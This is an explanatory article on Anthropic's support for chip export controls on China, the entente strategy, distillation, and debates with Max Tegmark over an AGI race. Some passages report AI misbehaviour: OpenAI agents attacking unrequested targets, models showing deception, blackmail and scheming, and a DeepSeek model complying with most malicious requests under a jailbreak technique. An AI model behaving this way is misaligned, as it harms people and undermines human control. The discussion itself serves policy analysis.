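# Anthropic's support for chip export controls on China alongside openness to cooperation on AI safety

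## Anthropic, AI chips and China: the background

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude family of AI models, wants the United States government to keep China from obtaining the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It also wants the government to seek agreement with China on AI safety. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the United States pursue "coordination with China on AI safety while also holding the line on export controls" (Amodei, 2026).

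The essay mainly outlines proposed American legislation on frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. Amodei published it weeks before Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress, as Stanton (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. The Greek outlet InfoCom summarised its measures on China in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei wants the government to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off remote access from China to data centres, and act harder against firms that copy American models by training on their outputs. He also wants better protection for the files and trade secrets that a rival could use to rebuild a model.

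Amodei connects the two requests through the American lead, which is how far the best American models are ahead of China's, usually a matter of months. He says tighter export controls would preserve that lead, and a company with a secure lead can develop its models more carefully. He also supported cooperation, praising the White House in a footnote for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

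### The company and its chief executive

Amodei and his sister Daniela founded Anthropic in 2021 with other former OpenAI researchers. They doubted that OpenAI was on course to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must legally weigh its public purpose, developing AI for the benefit of humanity, against its investors' profit. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, eleven days before the essay appeared, in the largest share offering on record.

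Amodei began as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014. He worked at Google Brain, which was Google's main AI research group at the time, and later at OpenAI, according to a Council on Foreign Relations interview with him. He signs most of the texts on China, though he has also written of "my and Anthropic's position" as a single position.

Amodei's reason for founding a company that builds the technology he worries about is what he calls a "Race to the Top". A developer that publishes its safety methods lets competitors adopt them, and one that attracts staff and customers with its safety practices gives competitors a motive to do so. Amodei concedes that this works better for a company in front, but that a company pushing to stay in front speeds up the whole field.

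### Chips and the controls on them

Chips matter because of scaling laws, which describe how a model gets smoothly better as its developer uses more computation to train it, other things being equal. Amodei was one of the researchers who first documented this pattern, while at OpenAI. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which he published in January 2025, illustrates it with invented numbers. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.

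A frontier developer needs a great deal of compute, the processing power used to train AI models and run them for users. Most of it comes from specialised chips working together in data centres. Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Compute is Anthropic's largest expense, and the company has committed more than $600 billion to about eight partners over a decade, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), a profile from the news site bdnews24.

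Few companies can supply such chips. Nvidia, in California, designs the ones most developers want. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them, and ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. China's best-known alternative is Huawei's Ascend series. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic cited an analysis that put Huawei's aggregate computing capacity at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei judged China to be several years behind the United States in making frontier chips in quantity.

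The US government first imposed broad limits on selling these chips to China in October 2022. It bans some chips and leaves others legal, and the list has moved several times:

- The H100, the best-known Nvidia chip of its generation, fell under the ban.
- The H800 complied with the 2022 limits, and Nvidia could sell it until the government tightened the rules in October 2023.
- The H20 is less efficient for training a model than for running a finished one. It was still legal in January 2025, when Amodei wrote that it should not be.
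- The H200 became the subject of dispute in January 2026, when President Trump eased the ban to let Nvidia sell it to China. Amodei called the decision "crazy" in an interview for Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

Separate controls cover chipmaking equipment. American rules alone cannot cut off the supply, because some essential suppliers are outside the United States. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei asked allied democracies to adopt similar measures. He also backed two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step towards tighter rules.

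Chinese developers can get around a ban on chip shipments by using smuggled chips or by renting time on American chips in data centres in other countries. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic described the democracies' advantage in compute as substantial, but said Chinese models were still close to the frontier because of smuggling, rented compute and distillation.

### Distillation and open weights

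Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer might send the stronger model a million programming problems, save the worked answers, and train its own model to produce similar answers. The developer's model then gains much of the stronger model's programming skill, and the developer uses far fewer chips and doesn't have to repeat the experiments and expensive training runs that produced the stronger model.

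That makes distillation a partial way around chip controls. Amodei wrote in July 2026 that distillation cannot bring China level with the United States but can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic had already given distillation as one reason for closing its services to Chinese-controlled firms. Under that rule, a firm is Chinese-controlled if companies headquartered in China own more than 50% of it, directly or through other firms, wherever it operates.

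An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numbers adjusted during training) anyone may download and run. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is an example. Claude is not, because customers can only send it requests through services that Anthropic or its partners operate. The difference matters for safety because a company that runs its own model can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but it can do neither once other people have copies of the weights.

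People often discuss distillation and open weights together, since many of the firms that Anthropic accuses of large-scale distillation also publish their weights. But a developer can distil a model without releasing the weights, or train an open-weight model without distilling anything. Both issues became part of a dispute in July 2026 after the release of Kimi K3, which The State of AI identified as the trigger. Reports suggested that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies signed a letter defending open weights, and some critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business.

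Amodei replied in a statement on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated such a ban. He said a ban would shield American AI firms from competition, which had never been his goal, and would do nothing about a model that China trained in secret for its army. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

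### Safety research and capability insights

Amodei wants some of what AI companies know, such as safety research, to spread, and some of it not to. Safety research is work on making AI systems behave as intended, inspecting and testing them, and preventing their misuse. For example, after the AI Action Summit, an intergovernmental meeting in Paris in February 2025, Anthropic issued a statement citing its own research showing that a model can learn to deceive its users and pursue unintended goals even when its training looked innocuous. That finding gives competitors something to test for but does not, on its face, help them build a more powerful model.

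A capability insight is knowledge that helps a developer build a stronger model, or build an equally strong one more cheaply. One common kind, which Amodei calls a "compute multiplier", is an improvement in design or engineering that gets more out of each chip. In his invented example, a twofold multiplier lets the developer reach 40% on the coding tasks for $5 million instead of $10 million. The developer could also spend the full $10 million and get a better model, which would score roughly 46% if the score rises at the same rate between his points. Amodei observes that companies nearly always choose the better model. He puts the frequent multipliers at about 1.2, the occasional ones at about 2 and the rare ones at about 10.

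A country short of chips can partly make up for the shortage with multipliers, which are algorithmic improvements that get more out of the same hardware. This is why Amodei's November list includes protecting confidential algorithmic information alongside chip controls. The Race to the Top, by contrast, depends on other companies adopting the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

### Statements and acts since 2024

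Amodei assembled the position over about two years. He began with *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024 mostly about what AI could do for medicine, poverty and mental health, as Losey (2024) described it in *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’*. In it he set out the entente strategy, his name for a coalition of democracies that gains a lead in AI and offers other countries its benefits in return for their support. (Max Tegmark, a physicist who opposes the strategy, attributes the name to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, as well as to Amodei.)

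In January 2025 Amodei argued for stronger chip controls in an op-ed with Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, as OODA Loop noted. His essay on DeepSeek followed within weeks.

The November essay is a sequel to Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean slowing the improvement of AI capabilities, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. The lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, date the essay to 12 September and suggest that it opened a new phase in the debate about AI.

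| Date | Statement or act | What it contributed on China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* | The entente strategy |
| January 2025 | Op-ed by Amodei and Pottinger | A case for stronger chip controls |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek essay (Amodei) | A defence of the controls after a Chinese firm's success |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement (Anthropic) | Democracies must lead in AI; governments should attend to the chip supply chain and to security risks |
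| 4 September 2025 | Service restriction (Anthropic) | Closure of Claude to Chinese-controlled firms |
| January 2026 | *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei) | No chips, chipmaking tools or data centres for the Chinese Communist Party; possible cooperation against biological weapons |
| May 2026 | Policy paper on AI leadership in 2028 (Anthropic) | A call to defend the democracies' lead in compute |
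| June 2026 | *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei) | A coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries |
| 27 July 2026 | Statement on open-weight models (Anthropic) | No ban on open weights; safety testing that China would have to join |
| 12 September 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei) | Pacing, including an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments |
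| 30 November 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei) | Safety coordination with China and export controls, stated together |

Amodei's request on chips has hardly changed since 2025, except to become more detailed. His view of what Beijing might agree to changed considerably, mostly in 2026. In January 2026 he called himself "generally a skeptic about most kinds of international cooperation on AI". He made an exception for biological weapons, arguing that dictatorships do not want mass bioterrorism either. In June he wanted countries to coordinate their safety rules, but he presented this as a task for the coalition.

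He went further in the July statement, writing that testing would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thought this might be possible, and still based that hope on the shared interest in preventing biological attacks. By September he was proposing that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones on the pace of AI development itself. He added that they should do so only as far as proves possible, and should take seriously how difficult it is to verify that the other side is keeping an agreement.

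Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had begun, around that summer, to speed up the building of its own successors. The second was that in July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that a more capable group, just as badly aligned, could do catastrophic damage, and he urged every frontier developer to act as if its own agents had been responsible.

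## The entente strategy

Amodei described the entente strategy in a short passage of *Machines of Loving Grace*, and Max Tegmark quoted most of it in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) before arguing against it. The strategy concerns what Amodei calls powerful AI, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at once. He thought such a system might be only a few years away, and he wanted democracies to have it first.

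### The plan of October 2024

The plan runs as follows:

1. A coalition of democracies secures its own supply of what AI needs, above all chips and the machines that make them.
2. Its developers scale quickly, which means training larger and larger models as fast as they can get the compute.
3. The coalition blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.
4. It uses its lead in AI, which may be only temporary, to gain military superiority. Amodei calls this the stick.
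5. It offers the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries, on condition that they support its efforts to promote democracy. This is the carrot.
6. As other countries join, the remaining adversaries become isolated. Eventually they do better by giving up the competition and taking the benefits than by fighting a stronger opponent.

Amodei hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union dissolved that year, and Francis Fukuyama's thesis that liberal democracy was the final form of government looked most plausible then. Amodei credited the name "entente" to RAND, whose researchers were preparing a paper on roughly the same strategy.

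He loosely compared the carrot to Atoms for Peace, a programme President Eisenhower launched in 1953. The United States gave other countries research reactors, fuel and training if they promised to use them peacefully. In both cases, a country with a dangerous technology shares the civilian uses to win support and keep some control over the military ones.

The nuclear precedent is only partly encouraging. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The Soviet Union never gave up competing; it had its own bomb and supplied reactors to its allies. An AI coalition would have one advantage over the reactor suppliers, because a company that runs its model in its own data centres can cut off a customer who breaks the terms. The coalition would lose that advantage wherever it handed over the chips themselves.

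### Why a lead, and for how long

*The Adolescence of Technology* gives Amodei's clearest case for needing a lead. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei fears that AI surveillance, propaganda and automated weapons will remove this limit on repression at home, and that a government with powerful AI could overwhelm any country without it.

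He was not sure that nuclear weapons would still deter such a government, since powerful AI might locate missile submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. A country could also fall to surveillance and propaganda without any clear moment at which to threaten retaliation. He also would not be satisfied with a balance of power in which both sides have powerful AI and neither can conquer the other, because each autocracy could still use its AI to make itself almost impossible to overthrow.

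So the coalition needs a lasting lead, because a government that expects to catch up in eighteen months has little reason to give up competing. In January 2026, Amodei described how a lead might grow by itself, because each generation of AI helps to design and train the next. He raised this mainly as a danger, in case an authoritarian government gained the lead first.

*2028*, a policy paper Anthropic published in May 2026, applies the same reasoning to the democracies. More chips let a developer run more experiments, the experiments turn up better algorithms, and the resulting models take over more of the research. Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months" and thought that tighter controls on chips and distillation could extend it to 12 to 24 months.

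The paper mostly describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has tightened the controls, and China does not match that year's big American releases until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the United States has left gaps in the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, but China has deployed them faster in its economy and its army, and Chinese companies are selling cheap, slightly inferior AI across the poorer parts of the world. Anthropic argues that having the best models does not guarantee the best position. It lists three other fronts: adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability while AI changes the economy.

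The Decoder noted that the paper appeared during President Trump's visit to China and a congressional debate over export controls. The paper is best read as advocacy. In both of its scenarios, the outcome depends on whether Washington tightens the controls. Anthropic left out a scenario in which Washington tightens them and China keeps up anyway, and one in which an American developer loses control of its own model.

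Some evidence also counts against the idea that an advantage in chips compounds. Anthropic says the gap in compute is growing, yet Chinese models have stayed close. The company blames ways around the controls and may be right, but a growing lead in models is still a prediction.

Amodei does not think chip denial can hold China back for more than a few years, because by then China will be making its own chips. Anthropic also warns that calling the competition a race can mislead, because it has no finish line. In such a contest, a lead of a few years is worth little unless something makes it permanent, and the only candidate in these texts is AI that improves itself. But self-improvement is also the process Amodei most wants to restrain, and by September 2026 he was citing AI's growing role in building its own successors as a reason to slow down.

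It is also unclear how large a lead the military part of the plan needs. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggested that a nation three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Three years is longer than the best case in Anthropic's paper. A 12-month gap could matter a lot in hacking, where an attacker can use a new model within weeks. It would probably matter less for drones or missiles, which a country still has to manufacture.

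### From speed to a buffer

The largest change in Amodei's strategy between 2024 and 2026 was in the purpose of the lead. In 2024 he told the coalition to scale quickly. In his January 2026 essay, he wrote that denying China chips could give democracies a buffer, which they could "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully while still finishing comfortably ahead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, judged the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements, which is true of its position on chips but not of the purpose it gives the lead.

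He did not think they could slow down much. The recipe for powerful AI is so simple, he argued, that if one company does not build it, another soon will, and if all the democracies stopped, the authoritarian countries would carry on. He hoped for a "slight moderation".

The buffer idea makes the strategy more defensible, but the coalition cannot use the same months of its lead for both military superiority and caution. If it is 18 months ahead and spends six months on extra testing, its lead shrinks to 12 months, assuming its rival keeps working at the same rate. Amodei admitted that building AI carefully is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead of authoritarian states, but he did not say how to divide the time between them.

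### Limits on the democracies

A coalition with overwhelming military power and total surveillance is better than an authoritarian one only if its members remain democracies. In January 2026 Amodei ranked the actors he feared might use AI to seize or abuse power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies that are competitive in AI second, ahead of both AI companies, including his own, and non-democratic countries with large data centres. He compared armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.

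His rule was that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He applied it to four uses:

- He would rule out mass surveillance of a country's own population altogether. The US Constitution would probably allow the government to record every conversation held in public, he noted, and AI could turn those recordings into a map of who is loyal.
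- He would also rule out mass propaganda aimed at citizens.
- He would allow fully autonomous weapons for defence against autocracies, but with great caution. His main fear was that a handful of people could operate an army of drones without needing anyone else's cooperation.
- He would allow the use of AI to plan strategy, under similar scrutiny.

By June he had turned these principles into proposals for legislation. He suggested banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and giving judges or a legal review panel some form of off switch. His proposals would also stop government agencies from buying Americans' personal data in bulk and analysing it for surveillance. Anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution or a regulatory penalty, would have a right to AI advice at least as capable as the government's own.

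Amodei also made such safeguards a condition of joining the coalition, whereas in 2024 he had asked countries only to support its strategy. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression, and in return they would share chips, equipment, intelligence and defence. Countries that are not natural allies could join later if they met the standards. Allowing this is slightly at odds with the January essay, in which Amodei urged caution about putting very large data centres in countries where the rule of law is weak.

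Amodei's design is weakest on enforcement. Every member keeps full authority over its own affairs, and he proposes no body to judge whether a member still qualifies. The coalition could withhold chips from a small member that slid towards autocracy, but it could hardly do that to the United States, which has the most power to abuse and is home to Nvidia and most of the leading developers.

A writer in Current Affairs attacked the premise more bluntly, accusing Amodei of a simplistic view in which good democracies must stop bad autocracies, and of arming the US military under a president who had just invaded another country. The first charge is unfair, since Amodei put democracies second on his list of dangers. The second is harder to dismiss, because the new safeguards were still only proposals in June 2026, when Anthropic's policy of providing AI to American defence and intelligence agencies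 was already in effect.

### What the offer means for Beijing

The last step of the 2024 plan requires a rival to weigh its prospects and accept the benefits offered, but Amodei has given the Chinese government several reasons to refuse.

One obstacle is that the June terms require a member to give up AI-powered repression, and Amodei believes that the Chinese Communist Party runs a high-tech surveillance state. Ordinary people in China might welcome better medicine and less surveillance, but the officials who would have to accept the offer would be giving up tools they use to stay in power in exchange for economic growth. In January Amodei also wrote that democracies should use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and he considered the view that autocracy might be unacceptable once powerful AI exists. A party leader in Beijing who read that could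 reasonably doubt that the coalition would let the party stay in power.

In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said that the Chinese Communist Party does not seek coexistence with the United States and wants to dominate the most critical technologies. If he is right, the party will not take the bargain until it has already lost. But if Beijing might settle for less than dominance, the case for such a confrontational strategy is weaker. The strategy itself might also harden Beijing's position. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another.

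The strategy in the later texts depends less on China's agreement. In January Amodei wrote that a dominant coalition could "contain" autocracies and limit their abuses. In May Anthropic expected a large lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade, and argued that talks on AI safety would go best from that position. In June Amodei still hoped the whole world would eventually join, but wrote that the coalition would be worth building even if that never happened, since it could contain and outcompete whoever stayed out.

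The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (2026) called this Cold War logic. The comparison is fair, but it also exposes a problem with the strategy. The United States contained the Soviet Union for more than forty years, while Amodei expects chip denial to work for only a few years and does not explain what would hold China back once it makes its own chips.

### Tegmark's suicide race

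The entente strategy assumes that whoever builds powerful AI first will be able to use it. Amodei expressed this assumption at Davos in January 2026, when he said that such power "is going to sit under the control of one country or another", according to Analytics India Magazine. Tegmark thinks that nobody may well be in control of it.

Tegmark calls the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) a suicide race because both sides lose if either one builds it, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a human, and he thinks both sides would lose because people are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it. He argues that if the United States races, China almost certainly will too, and both will then cut corners on safety.

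He gives several reasons for his pessimism about control:

- Most work on making models safe trains them not to say harmful things, which is different from training them not to want harmful things.
- The first AGI will probably be a hybrid of a language model with long-term memory and other software tools, and research on controlling such hybrids has barely begun.
- The leading companies spend much less on control than on capability.

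He also challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling an AGI. He said a company that claimed to have a secret plan would be lying, because it would want its competitors to have the plan too in case one of them won the race.

*Machines of Loving Grace* was easy to criticize because, as Mowshowitz observed in *AI #86* (2024), it describes what people could do with powerful AI if they had already avoided the bad outcomes and solved the problem of control. A strategy for reaching powerful AI first cannot assume they will have done so, especially when it recommends speed.

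Tegmark's alternative is to develop "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals, and to hold back AGI until its makers can show that it is safe. Each country would set its own safety standards out of self-interest, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft. For AGI, he wants numerical guarantees, similar to the limits on a nuclear reactor's yearly chance of a meltdown, and rules that cover development as well as release. The United States and China would not need to trust each other at first. Once both had rules, they would have a reason to harmonise them and to press other countries to follow.

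### Amodei's reply

Amodei's January essay contains the best available reply to Tegmark, though it does not name him. Amodei begins by denying that loss of control is inevitable, or even probable from first principles. The usual argument is that an AI trained to pursue many goals will learn that power helps with all of them and so come to seek it. He says this mistakes a loose argument about incentives for a proof. Anthropic's researchers have found that models do not pursue one goal single-mindedly. They pick up a range of humanlike personalities from their training text, and later training selects and shapes some of those.

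This is a good answer to the claim that the race can have no winner, because if there is a fair chance that the first powerful AI will do what its makers want, it matters who its makers are. It does much less to show that racing is safe. Amodei concedes that training a model is more an art than a science, that models have already shown deception, blackmail and scheming, and that misalignment is "a real risk with a measurable probability". He describes methods for reducing the risk, such as training Claude on a written constitution, inspecting models' inner workings and monitoring how they behave in use, but none of them produces the kind of number Tegmark wants to see before anyone builds an AGI.

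Amodei's other main argument is that democracies cannot remove the danger by stopping AI development, because authoritarian governments would continue it. A reader who replied to *The Hopium Wars* thought the disagreement depended on whether losing control of AI is more likely, or worse, than permanent authoritarian rule. That comparison matters, but China's response seems to matter more, judging by some invented numbers.

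Suppose that racing carries a 20% chance that humans lose control of AI and a 10% chance that an authoritarian government wins. If the democracies slow down alone, suppose the chance of losing control falls to 10% but the chance of an authoritarian victory rises to 40%. The total chance of disaster rises from 30% to 50%, so slowing down alone makes sense only if losing control is more than three times as bad as an authoritarian victory. If China slows down too and the chance of an authoritarian victory stays at 10%, the total is 20%, and slowing down is the better choice however one compares the two disasters.

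Tegmark expects China to hold back because no government wants its own AI to overthrow it. That is a real incentive, but his comparison with medicines overstates it. Unlike approving unsafe drugs, building AGI first might give a country a great deal of power over its neighbours if the AI turned out to be controllable. Tegmark's plan therefore depends on leaders in both Beijing and Washington being about as worried as he is. Amodei was certain of the opposite view, with no better support. In January he wrote that he did not see how anyone could persuade authoritarian countries to stop, given the value of the technology and the lack of any way to enforce a deal. By September he thought democratic governments should at least try to coordinate with them on the pace of AI development.

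Tegmark and Anthropic agree that a close race is dangerous. Anthropic warned in May that neck-and-neck competition would push companies on both sides to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. Its remedy is a large lead, while Tegmark's is to leave the race. As evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions, Anthropic cited a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Those figures support the view that it matters who is in front, but they don't show whether a developer becomes more careful when its lead grows.

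American companies also race each other, and a two-year lead over China would not stop OpenAI from trying to beat Anthropic. In January, Amodei wanted a common legal framework to govern competition within the democracies. But he also reported that US policymakers had largely rejected both export controls and AI regulation, even in the mild forms Anthropic was asking for. Without such a framework, the companies could use up the whole lead competing with one another.

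His June proposals partly fill the gap. Independent assessors would test every model above a certain level of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, called this an important argument, particularly from the head of an AI company. The proposals also bring Amodei closer to Tegmark than either man's language about the other side suggests. Tegmark had cited the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, as an example of the safety standards he wanted, and Amodei modelled his proposal on the same agency.

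They still differ on when the rules should apply. Tegmark would bar a developer from building an AGI until the developer could show that the system was controllable. Amodei's June proposal would let the developer build the model first, and the government's power would begin at deployment. That is late for the danger Tegmark has in mind, since a model its makers cannot control is already a problem inside the company. Amodei allowed for stricter rules if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and his calls later in 2026 for pacing move toward such rules.

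## The DeepSeek essay and the case for chip controls

Denying China chips helps the coalition only if access to chips largely determines who has the best models. In January 2025, just after Amodei and Matt Pottinger had called for stronger controls, the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to show that it doesn't. DeepSeek had released its V3 model in December and followed it with R1. Both came close to leading American models on some tests, and DeepSeek reported that training V3 had cost about $6 million. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, the largest such loss in American stock market history according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Many people concluded that China had caught up and that the export controls had failed.

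Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was roughly what anyone following the field should have expected, and that R1 was a lesser achievement. He took DeepSeek's account of its training at face value and set aside reports that the company had distilled Western models. His argument combines the scaling laws with two other patterns: the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability keeps falling, and developers occasionally find a new kind of training to scale up.

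### What falling costs predict

In 2020 Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about 1.68 a year. By 2025 he guessed the factor was about four, partly because the old estimate left out better hardware and more efficient engineering. At that rate, a model that costs $40 million to train this year would cost $10 million next year and $2.5 million the year after.

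He compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model that had cost "a few $10M's" to train. He described V3 as close to American models 7 to 10 months older. He didn't give Sonnet's exact cost, but $30 million will do for an example:

1. If costs fall by a factor of 4 a year, they fall by a factor of 4^(t/12) over t months. That is 2.2 over 7 months and 3.2 over 10 months.
2. A developer that starts 7 to 10 months after Anthropic should therefore be able to train an equally good model for between $9.4 million and $13.4 million.
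3. V3 was not equally good. Amodei put it about a factor of two lower on the scaling curve, so it performed like a model trained for half the money. That brings the predicted cost down to between $4.7 million and $6.7 million.

DeepSeek's reported $6 million is inside this range. Amodei's own calculation was rougher. He allowed for a full year of falling costs, doubled the result to account for the difference in quality, and concluded that a model about eight times cheaper would be on trend. DeepSeek's saving was probably smaller than that, so he called V3 on trend at best.

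The result depends on a guessed rate and an undisclosed cost, and changing either one moves the prediction:

| Yearly fall in cost | Assumed cost of Sonnet | Predicted cost of V3 | DeepSeek's $6 million is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 times | $20 million | $3.1–4.5 million | more than predicted |
| 4 times | $30 million | $4.7–6.7 million | as predicted |
| 4 times | $50 million | $7.9–11.1 million | less than predicted |
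| 1.68 times | $30 million | $9.7–11.1 million | less than predicted |

So Amodei could not show that V3 was exactly on trend. But even in the two rows that favour DeepSeek, V3 beat the prediction by less than a factor of two. People who compared its $6 million with the "billions" spent in America were claiming a factor of several hundred. They were also comparing different things, since the $6 million covered one training run and the billions covered whole companies.

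Amodei credited DeepSeek's engineers with real innovations. They had improved the key-value cache, in which a model stores its intermediate work on the text it has already read. They had also pushed further with "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. He considered it new that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected fall in cost.

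R1 added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes. Developers had recently begun using this method to teach models to reason step by step, and OpenAI had released the first well-known model trained this way, o1-preview, the previous September. So little money had gone into this stage that raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million still brought huge gains. Any company with a strong base model could therefore produce a good reasoning model cheaply, but Amodei expected that to end once the leading companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on this stage.

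### Why cheaper training doesn't save chips

Investors who sold Nvidia shares seem to have reasoned that if a good model needs fewer chips, developers will buy fewer chips. Amodei found the fall in the share price baffling.

If a company spends $100 million on a model and costs fall fourfold in a year, the next year it can train the same model for $25 million, or spend $100 million again and get a model that would previously have cost $400 million. On Amodei's invented scale, where ten times the money adds 20 percentage points on coding tasks, four times the money adds 12, so the company's score would rise from 60% to 72%. If customers will pay a great deal for those extra points, the company has good reason to keep its budget and look for more money. Economists call a similar pattern the Jevons paradox, after Jevons's observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more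 coal.

Events have supported Amodei on this. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, up from $57 billion a year earlier, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

Amodei concluded that efficiency gains make chip controls more important. A technique that doubles the useful work of every chip gives a company with 100,000 chips the equivalent of 100,000 more, but gives a company with 10,000 only 10,000 more. This holds if both companies know the technique. A Chinese company that kept a large efficiency gain secret would narrow the gap. But DeepSeek had published its methods, and Amodei expected American developers to apply any they had not already found.

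### Fifty thousand chips and several million

Amodei also denied that DeepSeek had succeeded with very little hardware. The company reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. He guessed that the major American AI companies had only two or three times as many.

The analysis firm SemiAnalysis believed that these chips were a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s. The H800s had probably reached DeepSeek before the government banned them, and the H20s were still legal. Any H100s must have been smuggled, though Nvidia said DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls. Amodei thought the mixture showed that the controls were working, since otherwise DeepSeek would have bought only H100s.

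This is a little too convenient, because Amodei also wrote that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than its American competitors. If so, the controls had not yet achieved much. His real claim was that the gap in chips would grow greatly with the next generation of data centres, and he never thought the controls could stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips.

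He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips. At DeepSeek's average of about $20,000 each, a million chips cost $20 billion. Smugglers can hide a billion dollars of trade, he argued, but they would struggle to hide ten billion, let alone a hundred. Several American companies would have the chips in any case, so the outcome depended on China:

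- If China got millions of chips, there would be two leading powers. Amodei doubted that they would stay balanced, since China could put more of its talent and money into military uses and has a larger industrial base to build on.
- If it didn't, the United States and its allies would lead alone, at least for a time. AI that helps to build better AI might then make a temporary lead last.

He thought China's own chips would not fill the gap soon. He and Pottinger had written in the op-ed that Huawei's Ascend chips were much less capable than Nvidia's best and that China might not be able to make enough of them. They noted that Huawei had no notable cluster of Ascend chips outside China, which suggested that it was struggling to supply even its home market. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, made a similar judgement later that year in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on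 the Stakes of AI Competition*, where he called hardware America's advantage "for the next several years".

Amodei added in a footnote that he wanted to deny China military dominance, not the benefits of AI in science, medicine or daily life. Chip controls are an imprecise way to do that, because hospitals and the military would run their models on the same chips.

### Does scarcity make engineers more efficient?

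The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, objected that a shortage of chips spurs Chinese engineers to get more out of each one. If that is right, the controls could be producing the competitors they are meant to hold back.

Amodei answered in 2025 that the controls were not the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations, because it had plenty of chips and very talented engineers. Anthropic answered more generally in its May 2026 paper, arguing that an advantage in chips compounds into better algorithms. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, sees little reason to expect companies with less compute to find improvements faster, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*.

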